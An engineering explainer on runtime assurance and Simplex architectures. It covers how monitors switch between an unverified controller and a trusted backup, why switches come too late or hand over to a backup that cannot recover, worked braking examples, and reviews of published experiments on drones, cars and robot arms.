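# Stress-testing the switching logic of runtime assurance and Simplex architectures

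## What runtime assurance is and what its switch must guarantee

Runtime assurance is a way of running a machine under a controller that nobody has proved to be safe. A separate component, the monitor, watches the machine while it operates and intervenes when the controller is about to bring it into danger. In the Simplex architecture, one form of runtime assurance, the monitor intervenes by transferring full control from the unverified controller to a simpler one that engineers trust. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial for control engineers, lists applications in road vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft, walking robots and robot arms.

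The design is attractive because engineers need to know very little about the unverified controller, which may be a large neural network that its developers retrain every week. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not repeat the safety verification after such a change, because the verification never covered that controller. But safety now depends on the handover. If the monitor switches at the wrong moment, or to a backup that cannot keep the system safe, nothing else in the design will catch the error.

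### The components and one control cycle

In control engineering, the plant is the physical system being controlled, such as a car, an aircraft or a chemical reactor. It has two controllers. The advanced controller normally runs the plant and performs well, but it has not been verified. The backup controller is less capable but simple enough to analyze. In a car, it might only brake. The monitor reads the plant's state, such as its current position and speed, and selects which controller is in charge. The advanced controller is also called the "primary" or "high-performance" controller, the backup the "safety", "baseline" or "high-assurance" controller, and the monitor the "decision module".

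The advanced controller can be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 whose student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a runtime assurance system, then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

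Digital controllers work in short cycles of fixed length, and the monitor makes its decision anew in each one. In the basic algorithm that Hobbs and colleagues give, a cycle runs as follows:

1. The monitor receives the current state of the plant and the command that the advanced controller proposes.
2. Using a model of the plant, it computes the state that this command would produce by the end of the cycle.
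3. It checks whether that predicted state lies in the claimed recoverable set, the set of states from which the designers believe the backup can keep the plant safe.
4. If the predicted state is in the set, the proposed command goes to the plant unchanged. If it is outside, the monitor discards the command and sends the backup's command instead.

The monitor tests each command before the plant executes it, so if a command fails, the backup takes over from the current state rather than from the bad state the command would have produced. The current state passed the same test one cycle earlier.

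In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) ran a learned controller on a physical wheeled robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. Their monitor has several backup controllers. In every cycle, it searches for one that could recover the robot from the predicted state and stores the one it finds. If the search fails in the next cycle, the stored backup takes over. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, under a tenth of the control period.

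Jäger and colleagues use a different test for giving control back. Their monitor waits until the robot is well inside a small region around the path. The handover from the advanced controller to the backup is called the forward switch, and the handover back is called the return switch. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the traditional Simplex design had no return switch, so the backup stayed in control permanently once it had taken over. By contrast, the basic algorithm above returns control as soon as a proposed command passes the test again.

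Switching is one of two common ways to intervene; the other is a filter, which keeps the advanced controller in the loop and adjusts its commands. In each cycle, a typical filter solves a small optimization problem to find the command closest to the proposed one that keeps the plant within its safety limits. The correction can therefore be slight, whereas a switch replaces the command entirely. Hobbs and colleagues write that filters intervene smoothly and without chatter but need more computation. Jäger and colleagues, however, note that the optimization may fail or finish too late, and that a filter's constraints can toggle on and off near the edge of the permitted region, causing chatter there too. Some designs use a filter for small violations and a switch for serious ones.

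### Where the design came from

The Simplex architecture began as a solution to a problem with software upgrades. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had found a way to improve the yield and quality of its product. The line manager refused to install the improvement because the last change to the control code had stopped the process completely and cost thousands of dollars, and the technician who wrote the code had left.

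The standard protection at the time was replication, which means running the same program on several computers and following the majority. Sha and colleagues pointed out that copies of a program share its bugs, and that voting leads to what they call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the new version, however good it is. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues proposed letting the programs differ. Two controllers may produce different outputs as long as both meet the same requirements, so a trusted one can back up an experimental one. To demonstrate this, they had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over without constant correction, and invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran. People could insert any bug into the application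 code without making the control worse.

Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to plasma-enhanced chemical vapor deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing, and examined the control problems that arise. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a thesis written under Sha, summarizes Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" as describing an architecture that switches between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem. Crenshaw argues that the idea has much wider uses.

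Learned controllers renewed interest in the design. A neural network trained by trial and error can outperform a hand-built controller, but engineers cannot read it line by line, and it is hard to prove how it will behave. Phan and colleagues (2019) noted that an error by a network controlling a vehicle can hurt someone, whereas an error by a Go program only loses a game. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) counted more than 200 papers on runtime assurance since 2020.

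*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that redundant copies remain vulnerable to the correlated faults common in learned components, which is a reason to choose a simpler backup of a different kind. Adhikary and Dey (2026) write in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that modern systems commonly use a two-layered design, with a primary controller that may be AI-enabled and a safety-focused backup. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) tests such a design on an inverted pendulum and on a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner.

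The most recent proposals extend the idea to vehicles and drones that rely on foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind today's AI assistants. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, consider complete verification of realistic learned systems out of reach for now. They recommend Simplex as the runtime layer because it separates what a model can do from what it is allowed to do. The model's authority is justified only to the extent that the monitor's test is sound.

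### The safe set and the recoverable set

The test depends on distinguishing two sets of states. The safe set contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment. For a car that must not touch an obstacle, it contains every state in which some gap remains, at any speed, even if the car will hit the obstacle a second later.

The recoverable set takes the future into account. Miller and colleagues call a set R of states recoverable if it meets two conditions:

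- R contains no unsafe state.
- From any state in R, one cycle under the backup controller leads to a state that is again in R.

Applying the second condition repeatedly shows that the plant's state never leaves R while the backup is in charge. Since R contains no unsafe state, the plant stays safe throughout. More than one set can meet both conditions, but any union of such sets also meets them, so there is a single largest one. "The recoverable set" means this largest set, which consists of all states from which the backup controller, taking charge now, keeps the plant safe from then on.

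The sources use different terms. Hobbs and colleagues call this report's safe set the "constraint set" and use "safe set" for a recoverable set. Jäger and colleagues use a "safe region of attraction", which is stricter because the plant must also settle close to its target.

A car approaching a stopped obstacle illustrates the difference between the two sets. Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and its backup controller only brakes, at 6 m/s². Phan and colleagues use the same kind of backup for a ground rover. A vehicle at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which for this car is 400/12, or 33.3 m. The recoverable set therefore consists of all states in which the gap to the obstacle is larger than v²/12.

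If the car is instead 25 m from the obstacle, still at 20 m/s, the state is safe because the car has not hit anything, but it is not recoverable. Even if the backup brakes at full strength from that moment, the car reaches the obstacle 1.7 seconds later at 10 m/s. With 25 m left, the state would be recoverable only if the car were traveling at less than 17.3 m/s.

The car's recoverable set meets the second condition. Every metre the car covers while braking reduces both the gap and the remaining stopping distance by one metre, so the difference between them does not change. If it was positive at the start, it is still positive when the car comes to rest.

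Whether a state is recoverable depends on the backup as much as on the state. A backup that braked at 9 m/s² would need only 22.2 m to stop, so the car at 25 m would be inside the set. Changing the backup controller therefore changes the boundary that the monitor has to enforce, even if the car, the road and the safety rule stay the same.

Most machines have no formula as short as v²/12, so their designers have to work with a claimed recoverable set. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways to build one into the monitor. The designers can compute a region in advance and store it, or the monitor can simulate the backup from the predicted state and check that the run breaks no rule and ends in some small set known to be safe indefinitely, such as a car at rest. Stored regions tend to be much smaller than the true recoverable set when the plant is complicated. Simulation avoids some of that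 loss but becomes more sensitive to noise and model error as the simulated run gets longer. A claimed set that is too small hurts performance because the monitor switches earlier than it had to, while one that is too large lets the monitor approve states from which there is no recovery.

### Why the switch is safe, and on what conditions

Miller and colleagues prove that a monitor which guards a recoverable set R keeps the plant safe, provided the plant starts in R. The monitor permits the advanced controller's command only if the next state would be in R, and otherwise puts the backup in charge.

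The proof is by induction on the number of cycles. The plant starts in R by assumption. Suppose it is in R at the start of some cycle. If the monitor permits the advanced controller's command, the next state is in R, because that was the condition for permitting it. If the monitor calls the backup, the next state is in R by the second condition in the definition. The plant is therefore in R at every cycle. R contains no unsafe state, so the plant never reaches one.

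The safety proof does not depend on the quality of the advanced controller. The proof holds even if the controller proposes the worst available command in every cycle, so a system can be proven safe while containing an unverifiable neural network.

To apply the rule to the car, suppose the control period is 0.1 seconds and the advanced controller has missed the obstacle and holds its speed, so the car covers 2 m per cycle. With 36 m left, the next gap would be 34 m, more than the 33.3 m needed to stop, so the monitor permits the command. With 34 m left, the next gap would be only 32 m, so the monitor rejects the command. The backup controller then brakes, and the car stops about 0.7 m short of the obstacle.

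If the monitor instead guarded the safe set and checked only whether the next state would be a collision, it would permit every command until the gap was 2 m, and the car would hit the obstacle at more than 19 m/s despite braking. Miller and colleagues show with a three-state example that such a rule fails in general. Looking further ahead does not fix it, because for any horizon one can construct a plant in which the inevitable violation lies just beyond it. Similarly, predicting the car's unchecked course 1.7 seconds ahead would just suffice at 20 m/s, but at 30 m/s the monitor would need to predict 2.5 seconds ahead. In their simulations of vehicles and aircraft, Miller and colleagues commonly found scenarios in which monitors that guarded the safe set failed to prevent a violation.

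Keeping the plant inside the recoverable set can also rule out safe behavior. In a second example from Miller and colleagues, the monitor keeps the plant out of a state from which the advanced controller would return to safety, because the backup would fail there. The monitor will likewise restrict an advanced controller that can steer around obstacles if its backup can only brake.

The proof is short because its assumptions do much of the work, and each of them can fail in a real machine.

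The monitor must know the exact state, but Miller and colleagues acknowledge that it usually does not, because sensors and estimation software supply a set of possible states or a best guess with an error. If the car's sensor overstates every gap by 2 m, the monitor in the example will switch one cycle later, with 32 m left, and the car will hit the obstacle at 4 m/s. A cautious monitor can require every state compatible with the measurements to pass the test, which makes it switch sooner.

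The proof also assumes that the monitor reads the state, decides and changes the controller in the same instant, and that the backup's command acts on the plant immediately. It further assumes that a handover has no adverse effects, so it would allow one in every cycle.

The model must also be correct. The monitor computes the next state from equations, and its conclusion holds for the real plant only as far as the plant obeys them. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model become invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. Jäger and colleagues found that predicting a single step was enough to keep their robot safe in a simulation that used the same equations as the proof. To find out how far ahead the monitor had to predict under more realistic conditions, they used a simulator with dynamics missing from those equations and compared the answer with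 the physical robot. Even with a correct model, checking the state at fixed moments does not by itself rule out a violation between checks.

Finally, the backup must be correct. The second condition in the definition concerns what the backup controller does from every state in R with the actuators it has. For the car, it requires the brakes to deliver 6 m/s² whenever the monitor triggers them. At 5 m/s² the car would need 40 m to stop, so a switch at 34 m would be 6 m too late even if the monitor's rule had been executed exactly.

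The switch can have three defects when these assumptions fail. If the monitor misjudges the state or the handover takes time, the switch may be late, meaning that the backup takes effect only after the plant has left the recoverable set. If the model or the backup is worse than the designers assumed, the claimed recoverable set contains states from which the backup cannot recover, and a handover from one of those states fails even though it appears to be on time. If each handover takes time or disturbs the plant, chattering, in which the monitor switches rapidly back and forth between the two controllers, can cause harm that the proof does not account for.

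## Switching too late

A forward switch is late if the backup's commands begin to act on the plant only after the plant has left the recoverable set. A switch can therefore be late even if the monitor triggers it while the plant is still inside that set.

The recovery margin puts a number on this. It is the distance between the plant's state and the edge of the recoverable set at the moment the backup takes effect, with a positive sign if the state is inside the set and a negative sign if it is outside. For the car whose backup brakes at 6 m/s², a convenient measure is the gap g to the obstacle minus the distance the car needs to stop from its speed v:

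m = g − v²/12

When the monitor in the earlier example switched with 34 m left at 20 m/s, the car stopped with a margin of 0.7 m before the obstacle. If the margin m is negative, the car hits the obstacle at √(12·|m|) metres per second. Switching 1 m too late causes an impact at 3.5 m/s, and switching 10 m too late causes one at 11 m/s.

The states of more complicated machines combine positions, speeds and angles, which share no unit of distance, so it is easier to express the margin as how much later the handover could safely have happened.

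A switch can be late because the monitor tests for the wrong condition, because time passes between the test and the backup's first action, or because information about the danger reaches the monitor too late.

### Looking ahead for unsafe states

Many monitors predict the states the advanced controller will take the plant through and switch to the backup if any of them is unsafe. The earlier three-state example from Miller and colleagues shows why this fails. The plant starts in q0, the unsafe state is qB, and q1 lies between them.

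- From q0, the backup keeps the plant in q0, while the advanced controller moves it to q1.
- From q1, both controllers move the plant to qB.

Suppose the monitor looks one step ahead. At q0 it predicts q1, which breaks no safety rule, so it permits the command. At q1 it predicts qB and calls the backup, but the backup also moves the plant to qB. The monitor applied its rule correctly both times, but it had to intervene at q0 to keep the plant out of qB. The only nonempty recoverable set contains q0 alone, and a monitor that kept the plant in this set would have rejected the step to q1.

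A monitor with a longer lookahead can still switch too late if the path to the unsafe state is also longer. Suppose ten safe states, q1 to q10, lead to the unsafe state qB, and from each of them both controllers can only move the plant to the next state. A monitor that looks five steps ahead from q0 checks only q1 to q5, so it permits the first step. It first detects qB when the plant is at q6, but the plant has been beyond recovery since q1.

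The prediction follows the advanced controller, but safety depends on what the backup could do. A fixed horizon is enough only if the backup can recover the plant whenever the predicted violation is at least one horizon away. To establish this, designers have to work out which states the backup can recover from, which is the same problem as finding the recoverable set. Short horizons also made the monitor react too late in a driving benchmark from *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

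Some newer methods include the backup in the prediction. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a comparative review, describes one called gatekeeper. Gatekeeper predicts a run in which the advanced controller continues for some time and then hands over to the backup, and it searches for the latest handover for which it can certify the whole run. If it finds one later than the present moment, the advanced controller keeps control. The plant may pass through a state from which the backup would fail, as long as the advanced controller is predicted to bring it out before the handover. A monitor that keeps the plant within the recoverable set would not allow this. During that stretch, safety depends on the advanced controller behaving as predicted.

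#### The experiments of Miller and colleagues

In 2023, Miller and colleagues compared three monitors in five simulated scenarios. In each scenario a follower tries to stay close behind a leader and breaks the safety rule if it comes too close:

- **Cruise control:** two cars drive in one lane. The advanced controller always accelerates or brakes at full strength, while the backup adjusts its acceleration in proportion to the errors in position and speed.
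- **Plane:** two vehicles steer in a plane, with the leader driving in circles.
- **Plane with obstacle:** a rectangular obstacle also stands in the follower's path.
- **Aircraft:** the follower must avoid the leader, the ground and buildings in three dimensions.
- **Fleet:** one monitor switches the controllers of four followers flying in a V.

Two of the monitors predict the plant's future states. The simulation-based monitor simulates the advanced controller, starting from states estimated from the sensor data. The reachability-based monitor computes a region that contains every state the plant could reach, so it includes cases that the simulations could miss. In the cruise-control scenario, Miller and colleagues had a formula for the recoverable set, so they used that set in both monitors. In the other scenarios the recoverable set was too hard to compute, so both monitors used the safe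 set instead.

The third monitor is a neural network that learned when to switch by trial and error. In training it received a point for every step in which the advanced controller was in charge and a penalty for reaching an unsafe state. Miller and colleagues prove how large the penalty must be. Rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, so a run can earn at most r/(1−γ), where r is the highest reward for one step. They set the penalty to r/(γⁿ(1−γ)), where n is the number of states. A fixed switching rule that ever reaches an unsafe state does so within n steps, because otherwise it would revisit a state and repeat the same safe cycle forever. The penalty, even after discounting, therefore exceeds everything the run could earn and makes the total negative. If the best achievable total is zero or more, the rule that achieves it must be safe.

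The experiments used the maximum length of a run in place of n. For cruise control, with γ = 0.995 and 150 steps, the penalty is about 424 points, while a run can earn at most 200.

The table gives the results over three variations of the starting position and speed (one for the fleet). The first figure in each cell is the shortest time to collision during the run, in milliseconds. A negative value means the follower broke the safety rule. The second figure is the share of time the advanced controller was in control.

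| Scenario | Simulation-based | Reachability-based | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | −576 to 335; 66–70% | −19,000 to 617; 12–19% | 617 to 680; 54–72% |
| Plane | 111 to 122; 65–69% | 153 to 179; 20–36% | 86 to 104; 48–53% |
| Plane with obstacle | 34 to 62; 51–52% | 32 to 76; 76–78% | 179 to 208; 49–54% |
| Aircraft | 373 to 374; 66% | 482 to 530; 65–66% | 639 to 667; 86–89% |
| Fleet | not reported | 0.95; 54% | 212; 47% |

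Three runs broke the safety rule, two under the simulation-based monitor and one under the reachability-based monitor. Miller and colleagues explain such failures with the three-state example. But all three happened in cruise control, the only scenario where these monitors supposedly guarded the recoverable set. In theory, a monitor that guards this set cannot fail if the run starts inside it. The variations changed the follower's starting position and speed, so the failed runs may have started outside the set, but Miller and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. In the scenarios where the monitors guarded the safe set, no run in the table broke the rule, although the fleet came within a millisecond of breaking it. The three-state example is still a valid counterexample, but these runs are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice.

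Time to collision is also a poor measure of the recovery margin. The car that is 25 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s has 1.25 seconds to collision but can no longer stop in time. A car moving at 1 m/s with 1 m left has only one second, but it can stop within 10 cm.

No run with the learned monitor broke a safety rule, including runs on variations it had not trained on. It used the advanced controller more than the reachability-based monitor did in cruise control, in the plane and in the air, and less in the other two scenarios. Its only large gain over the simulation-based monitor was in the aircraft scenario.

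The learned monitor has only been observed to be safe, though, because the theorem covers the best possible switching rule, which training only approximates. Miller and colleagues chose the final network from those that had been safe in their evaluations. It then had no failures in 100 randomized runs per scenario, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The reachability-based monitor had no failures in that test either. A learned monitor also puts an unverified network where the Simplex design relies on a trusted component.

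The learned monitor was much faster, taking 3 to 6 milliseconds on average, whereas the reachability-based monitor took 876 milliseconds for the fleet and the simulation-based monitor took more than 360 milliseconds for the aircraft. The plant's state keeps changing while the monitor computes, so a monitor that checks for exactly the right set of states can still switch too late.

### The time between the check and the backup's first action

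Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) worked out how far ahead a monitor has to look when its software takes time to act. In *SOTER*, their framework for programming safe robots, the monitor and both controllers are separate programs that run periodically. The monitor runs every Δ seconds, and each controller runs at least that often. When the monitor hands over control, the backup does not act until its next scheduled run.

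Desai and colleagues describe the typical Simplex monitor as one that checks whether the plant could break the safety requirement within one period. Their rule doubles this: the monitor must call the backup unless the plant is certain to stay in the recoverable set for the next 2Δ seconds, whatever the advanced controller does. The reason becomes clear from the worst case:

1. At time t, the check passes. No possible sequence of commands can take the plant out of the set before t + 2Δ.
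2. The monitor checks again at t + Δ. This time the check fails, and the monitor hands over control.
3. The backup runs at least once in every period, so it issues its first command by t + 2Δ.
4. The advanced controller's last command may act on the plant until then, but the check at time t already allowed for that. The backup therefore takes over while the plant is still in the set.

If the monitor checked only one period ahead, its check at time t would protect the plant only until t + Δ. The backup might not act until t + 2Δ, and the plant could leave the set in between. Returning control to the advanced controller requires the same two-period margin. Desai and colleagues let the monitor return control only in states from which no controller could take the plant out of the set within 2Δ, so that the monitor can still intervene in time if the advanced controller immediately does something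 dangerous.

The rule requires knowing which commands the advanced controller can issue, but not how the controller works. For example, Desai and colleagues apply it to a drone's battery, with a backup that lands the drone. The monitor takes the current charge and subtracts the most that any command could use in two periods. If the remaining charge would not be enough to land from the drone's maximum height, the backup takes over.

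#### The car with delays

The earlier calculation for the car assumed that the brakes act the moment the monitor decides. Suppose instead that the monitor and the backup each run every 0.1 seconds, and that the brakes need another 0.3 seconds to respond. The time from the last passed check to the first braking is then up to T = 2 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5 seconds. Suppose also that the advanced controller, which has not noticed the obstacle, can accelerate at a = 3 m/s² during that time. With brakes that deliver b = 6 m/s², the gap the car needs at the check is

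d = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and the last is the stopping distance from its new speed. At v = 20 m/s, the car covers 10.4 m before braking and reaches 21.5 m/s, from which it needs 38.5 m to stop. The required gap is therefore 48.9 m instead of 33.3 m. The delay itself adds 10 m, and almost all of the rest comes from the higher speed, which lengthens the braking distance by 5.2 m.

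Now suppose the monitor switches when the gap falls below 40 m. This threshold does not allow for the delay before the brakes act, although it exceeds 33.3 m and covers the two software periods, which by themselves raise the required gap to 39.4 m. In the worst case, the gap is just above 40 m at one check, so the advanced controller continues. When the brakes begin to act half a second later, the gap is 29.6 m and the car needs 38.5 m to stop. The recovery margin is −8.9 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 10.3 m/s, or 37 km/h.

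The two-period rule accounts only for the time the software takes. Designers also have to add the delay of the brakes, or of any other actuator, either to the lookahead, as here, or to the model they use to compute the recoverable set.

Looking further ahead makes the monitor switch earlier. If the software ran only every 0.5 seconds, the car would need a gap of 76 m at the same speed. Desai and colleagues also observe that long periods move the switching boundary away from the obstacles and leave the slower backup in control across much of the workspace. With the period they chose, their drone flew a test course in 14 seconds. The advanced controller alone took 10 seconds but risked a collision, and the backup alone took 24.

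#### The stress test of SOTER

Desai and colleagues then tested their drone software in simulation for 104 hours. The drone flew about 1,500 km between randomly chosen points in a model city. On 109 occasions a backup took over and averted a potential failure. The advanced controllers were in control more than 96% of the time.

The drone also crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. Each time, the monitor had switched to the backup, but the computer did not run the backup soon enough for the drone to recover. If the 109 averted failures do not include the crashes, as the wording implies, roughly one in four of the handovers needed to prevent a failure came too late.

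These crashes do not contradict the proof of the two-period rule, which assumes that the backup runs at least once in every period. The software relied on the timers of an ordinary operating system, which does not guarantee when a program will run. Desai and colleagues say that a real-time operating system, which is built to run each program by its deadline, could have avoided the crashes. This is plausible because it addresses the assumption that failed, but they left trying one to future work. Two years later, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020), in *SOTER on ROS*, moved the framework to the widely used Robot Operating System, which despite its name is a software layer for robots and not a real-time operating system. They demonstrated it on a simulated drone and two simulated delivery robots and did not report repeating the stress test.

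A real-time operating system can guarantee that programs finish on time only if its designers know each program's worst-case running time, which can be far longer than the average. For the monitor of Jäger and colleagues, the worst case was almost 150 times the average, a discrepancy that they say needs further investigation. They also say that their offline verification does not yet include several effects, including actuator delay.

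Recent work treats timing as part of the safety proof. *CIPS* (2026) notes that runtime monitoring methods usually assume instantaneous or fixed-rate checks, and instead computes the longest delay between checks that keeps the plant safe. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) applies this idea to controllers whose safety certificates expire. The system allows for the time it needs to compute a new certificate, and calls the fallback controller if the current certificate might expire before the next check. The proof still assumes that the switch to the fallback is instantaneous, the step that failed in all 34 of SOTER's crashes.

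### Learning of the danger too late

The two-period rule starts from the plant's current state, but a monitor usually has an older one because cameras and other sensors take time to collect, process and transmit data. If the car's measurements are 0.2 seconds old, T grows by 0.2 seconds and the measured gap at which the monitor must switch rises from 48.9 m to 55.4 m.

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) builds this allowance into a shield, a form of runtime assurance that replaces each unsafe command with a safe one. The shield has only the state from several steps ago and the commands that the car has issued since. It computes every state that the car and its surroundings could have reached in the meantime and permits a command only if it is safe for all of them. A pedestrian, for example, is assumed to move up to 1 m in any direction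 in each half-second step.

They tested the shield in a driving simulator with a deliberately reckless automated driver. One scenario was an intersection with another car that might brake or accelerate at any time, and the other was a crosswalk with pedestrians. With longer delays the shield made the car brake earlier, and it prevented a collision in every test. Preparing the shield takes longer as the delay grows. For the intersection, it took 13 seconds for a delay of one step and 167 seconds for three.

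This method needs a known upper limit on the delay, which may not exist if the monitor has to infer a problem from indirect signs. Detection delay is the time between the start of a problem and the monitor's alarm, and a missed detection is a problem that never triggers an alarm. If the alarm comes only after the plant has left the recoverable set, the plant is no safer than after a missed detection.

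The available time has to cover detection and everything that follows it. Suppose the obstacle comes into view 60 m ahead of a car traveling at 20 m/s. Since the monitor has to switch at 48.9 m, the car has 11.1 m, or 0.55 seconds, to recognize the obstacle. Any further delay reduces the recovery margin.

#### Finding the deadline

Judging whether an alarm came too late requires knowing when the last chance to intervene passed. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) measured this for a robot arm that carries an object on a flat tray at full speed. Beyond a certain point, even an emergency stop cannot prevent the object from sliding off. They replayed a failed run and triggered the stop halfway to the moment of failure. If the object stayed on the tray, they tried a later moment, and if it fell, an earlier one. They repeated this until they found two neighboring time steps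 where stopping at the first prevented the fall and stopping at the second did not. They did this both in simulation and on a physical robot, resetting the object for each attempt.

Their comparison also shows why a monitor can't just raise the alarm earlier. They tested existing detectors that flag anything unlike the successful runs in their training data. In simulation these detectors caught every failure, but only around 38% of their alarms were correct. The figures imply that they also flagged every successful run, and the alarms usually came in the first quarter of the movement. Such a detector avoids switching too late, but it hardly ever lets the robot finish a task.

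A fair comparison therefore holds the rate of false alarms fixed. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this for vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models often output a series of actions, 50 in this case, and process no new images until the series ends. If an object slips from the gripper early on, the robot may continue for seconds as if still holding it.

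The monitor of Liu and colleagues predicts how the camera images should look if the planned actions are working and raises an alarm if the actual images differ too much. The same model then takes about 0.29 seconds to plan new actions, while the robot follows the old plan for three more control steps. Liu and colleagues count a detection as timely only if the new actions begin while recovery is still possible. With false alarms in about 5% of successful runs, the monitor caught 77.9% of failures in time and missed the rest or caught them too late. A version without access to the planned actions caught only 48.6% in time. All of these tests took place in simulation, and the robot had no separate trusted backup.

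#### How often alarms come too late

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing monitors raise alarms early enough to be useful. They ran two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated tasks with a robot arm and saved the complete state of the robot and the model every 8 or 10 steps. They restarted the simulation 128,340 times from states saved in 1,562 original runs, 262 of which had failed, and recorded how often the robot still completed its task.

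From each saved state, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tried two responses. In one, the model continued. In the other, the robot first carried out a fixed recovery movement, in which it paused, set down any object it was holding and drew back, and then the model tried again. Small random disturbances made the repeated runs differ. They call a state recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success is at least one half, and they call the last such state in a run the recoverability horizon. An alarm after the horizon corresponds to a late switch.

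Recovery often stopped being possible early in the run, or was never likely from any saved state. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 runs on the harder set of tasks. If the model continued, only 14 of these runs contained a recoverable state, and the median horizon was step 44 of the 220 allowed. With the recovery movement, 33 runs contained a recoverable state, and the median horizon was step 64. In 32 runs, neither response was likely to succeed from any saved state.

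When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured the horizon for a model that simply continues, each monitor raised its alarm too late, after the horizon, in more than half of the runs that had both an alarm and a horizon. One monitor, which counts how long the arm has gone without moving noticeably, raised its alarm at step 133 on average in the failed OpenVLA-OFT runs.

This result makes the monitors look worse than they are, because it is hard for any alarm to come before a horizon that closes early. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated that an alarm at a random moment would come after the horizon in about 73% of the recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures. On the harder tasks, monitors that read the model's internal activations were good at telling failed runs from successful ones, but their timing was indistinguishable from chance, so a monitor can detect failures well and still be of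 little use for preventing them.

More sensitive monitors would not necessarily help, because false alarms also do harm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate that if every alarm stops the robot and restarts the task, even a detector that recognized every failure at the first step would do more harm than good on the harder tasks once it raised false alarms in more than 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs. The monitor that counts steps without movement had a false-alarm rate of about 7%.

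The horizon depends on the response as well as on the robot's state. The recovery movement helped OpenVLA-OFT on the harder tasks, but it reduced the number of recoverable runs when the researchers had weakened the model with stronger disturbances. In 8 of 20 failed runs that they examined more closely, the probability of success with the recovery movement fell and rose again by more than chance would explain. The search that Shangguan and colleagues used assumes that once a stop is too late, every later stop is too late as well. This is reasonable for an object sliding off a tray, but the search would be unreliable in cases like these 8 runs.

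These results do not transfer directly to a Simplex system. All 262 failures were timeouts, not collisions, and the recovery movement was a simple, unverified script. A backup designed for the plant might still work after a later switch. Designers of a Simplex system still cannot judge a monitor by its detection rate alone. They have to compare the time of each alarm with the last moment at which their own backup would have worked.

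If detection delays vary but follow a known pattern, designers can at least estimate the remaining risk. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) cites work by Kaczmarek that measures how often a monitor misses a problem, how often it raises a false alarm and how long it takes to respond. Kaczmarek's work then uses these figures to calculate a limit on the probability of failure over a given period. Al-Eryani also proves that corrupted measurements can make the switching condition impossible for any monitor to evaluate.

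## Handing over to a backup that cannot recover

A plant can fail even if its monitor switches at the intended moment, because the claimed recoverable set may include states from which the backup cannot recover.

Rain is enough to cause this defect in the example car. Its designers assumed that the brakes deliver 6 m/s², so at 20 m/s the monitor switches when the gap is 48.9 m. Suppose the wet road allows only 4 m/s². As before, the car covers 10.4 m and speeds up to 21.5 m/s before the brakes act, which leaves 38.5 m. The car could just stop in that distance on a dry road, but on the wet road it needs 57.8 m, so it hits the obstacle at about 12.4 m/s, or 45 km/h.

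Faster software would not have prevented the collision, because the car would have needed 50 m to stop even if the brakes had acted the instant the monitor switched. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common precaution, which is to shrink the claimed set by the most the state can change in one cycle. That would not have prevented the collision either, because the change is about 2 m for the car, which was 19 m short of the distance it needed to stop.

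Engineers can distinguish this defect from a late switch by checking the state in which the backup took effect. After a late switch, that state is outside the claimed recoverable set. If the state is inside the claimed set, or on its edge as here, and the backup still fails, the claimed set is wrong.

### Why the claimed set can be too large

In the wet-road example, the designers' model was wrong about the car's brakes. A model can also be wrong about the surroundings. In *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone flying past an obstacle that extended 0.66 to 0.80 m from its center. A safety filter that assumed 0.30 m let the drone collide in all 20 trials. In their own design, which switches to a backup, the advanced controller also assumed 0.30 m, but the backup allowed for 0.80 m. All 20 of those flights were safe. The researchers deliberately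 gave the filter the wrong size, so the collisions don't show that such filters usually fail.

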